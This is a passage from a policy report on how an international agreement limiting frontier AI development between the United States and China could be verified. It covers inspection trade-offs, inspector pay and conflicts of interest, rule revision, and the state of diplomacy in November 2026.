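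The underlying trade-off is old. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes it as a feature of any agreement with monitoring, and says that the harm to security can outweigh the benefits of a deal. The hidden antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations are an example of monitoring equipment serving another purpose. Daley's further claim that the problem is self-reinforcing is plausible, but it is supported only by argument, without measurements or a case where better technology wrecked an agreement. Seismology is a partial counterexample, because better seismometers could reduce the need for visits while revealing little about the host's other secrets.

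This suggests that the cycle depends on how much unrelated information a monitoring tool collects. Daley's main remedy is "filterability", his term for the idea that the inspected government should be able to verify what a device collected, what monitors kept and what they passed on, without trusting their promises. He mentions research that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it a conjecture that a whole regime could do the same against a determined state.

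Daley also wants experts whom both sides trust to test claims about evasion, so that opponents cannot present every imaginable trick as proof that verification is impossible. Joint tests could begin before negotiations do. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system, and he warns that there is less time for AI.

Governments could also give inspectors less access if they made the penalties stronger. If a violator would gain 10 units when undetected and lose 2.5 when caught, the deterrence condition given earlier requires a chance of detection above 80%. If the loss rose to 10 units, the chance would only have to exceed 50%. Inspectors might reach 50% by counting chips and reading power meters, but might need the logs to reach 80%. However, both governments would have good reason to doubt that anyone would impose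 the penalty on the United States or China.

Delaying disclosure is a less promising answer. Reports that arrived six months late would reveal little about a laboratory's current plans, but they would also come too late to give warning. Daley stresses that the other side gets no warning if it detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

### Paying inspectors and revising the rules

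Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The companies could hire away the people an inspectorate trains. The OPCW already loses experienced inspectors because it limits staff to seven years.

Governments could afford to match the salaries. A hundred specialists at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about the 2025 price of 3,200 H100s. The obstacle is more likely to be political, as diplomats might object to inspectors who earn several times as much as the head of the organisation. The inspectorate would not need a hundred specialists, because technicians on ordinary salaries could count chips and check seals while a smaller group of specialists looked for disguised workloads. An agreement as strict as MIRI's would also put many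 AI researchers out of work, which should make recruitment easier.

Those researchers would have conflicts of interest. An inspector might own shares in a former employer, hope for a job at the company under inspection, or learn something useful to its competitor. The inspectorate could require staff to sell their shares and wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected. This would make the jobs less attractive, so the inspectorate would probably have to pay people during the waiting period. Experts seconded from governments would avoid some of these commercial conflicts but bring back the divided loyalties that troubled UNSCOM.

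The rules would also become outdated quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every six to 24 months. MIRI's draft lets the head of the inspectorate change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, so either the United States or China could restore an outdated limit by not approving the change. Negotiators could instead schedule regular reductions in the threshold that took effect unless both countries voted to postpone them.

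A violator would need fewer chips to exceed a lower limit, so the inspectorate would need new sampling plans and probably new equipment. Each revision of the limit should therefore include an updated test of what inspectors can detect.

### Where the United States and China stood in November 2026

Official talks between the United States and China had produced promises to communicate but no reported right to inspect. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said one aim of the dialogue was to prevent a misunderstanding between the two countries, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

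The planned channel for AI incident alerts depends on a government choosing to report its own accident. It gives the other side no way to check a data centre, obtain a log or question an engineer. The plan to share test methods could still help prepare for inspections, because inspectors from two countries would need to agree on what a test result meant.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, speaking at the regional summit in the city the same day, opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had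 restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, a move China opposed.

Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This commitment would be especially hard to verify because inspectors would need to see how armed forces make decisions in a crisis.

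Neither government has yet had to decide whether to accept foreign inspectors. Xi's call for coordination does not commit China to open its data centres, and Trump's objection to global rules does not strictly exclude a reciprocal agreement between the two countries. But the United States has a particular reason to hesitate if it believes it is ahead. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China would gain from slowing everyone else down while it tried to catch up. Daley makes a related point about his more modest agreement, that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead has little reason to accept monitoring, whereas two countries that both fear being surprised might each want to see what the other is doing.
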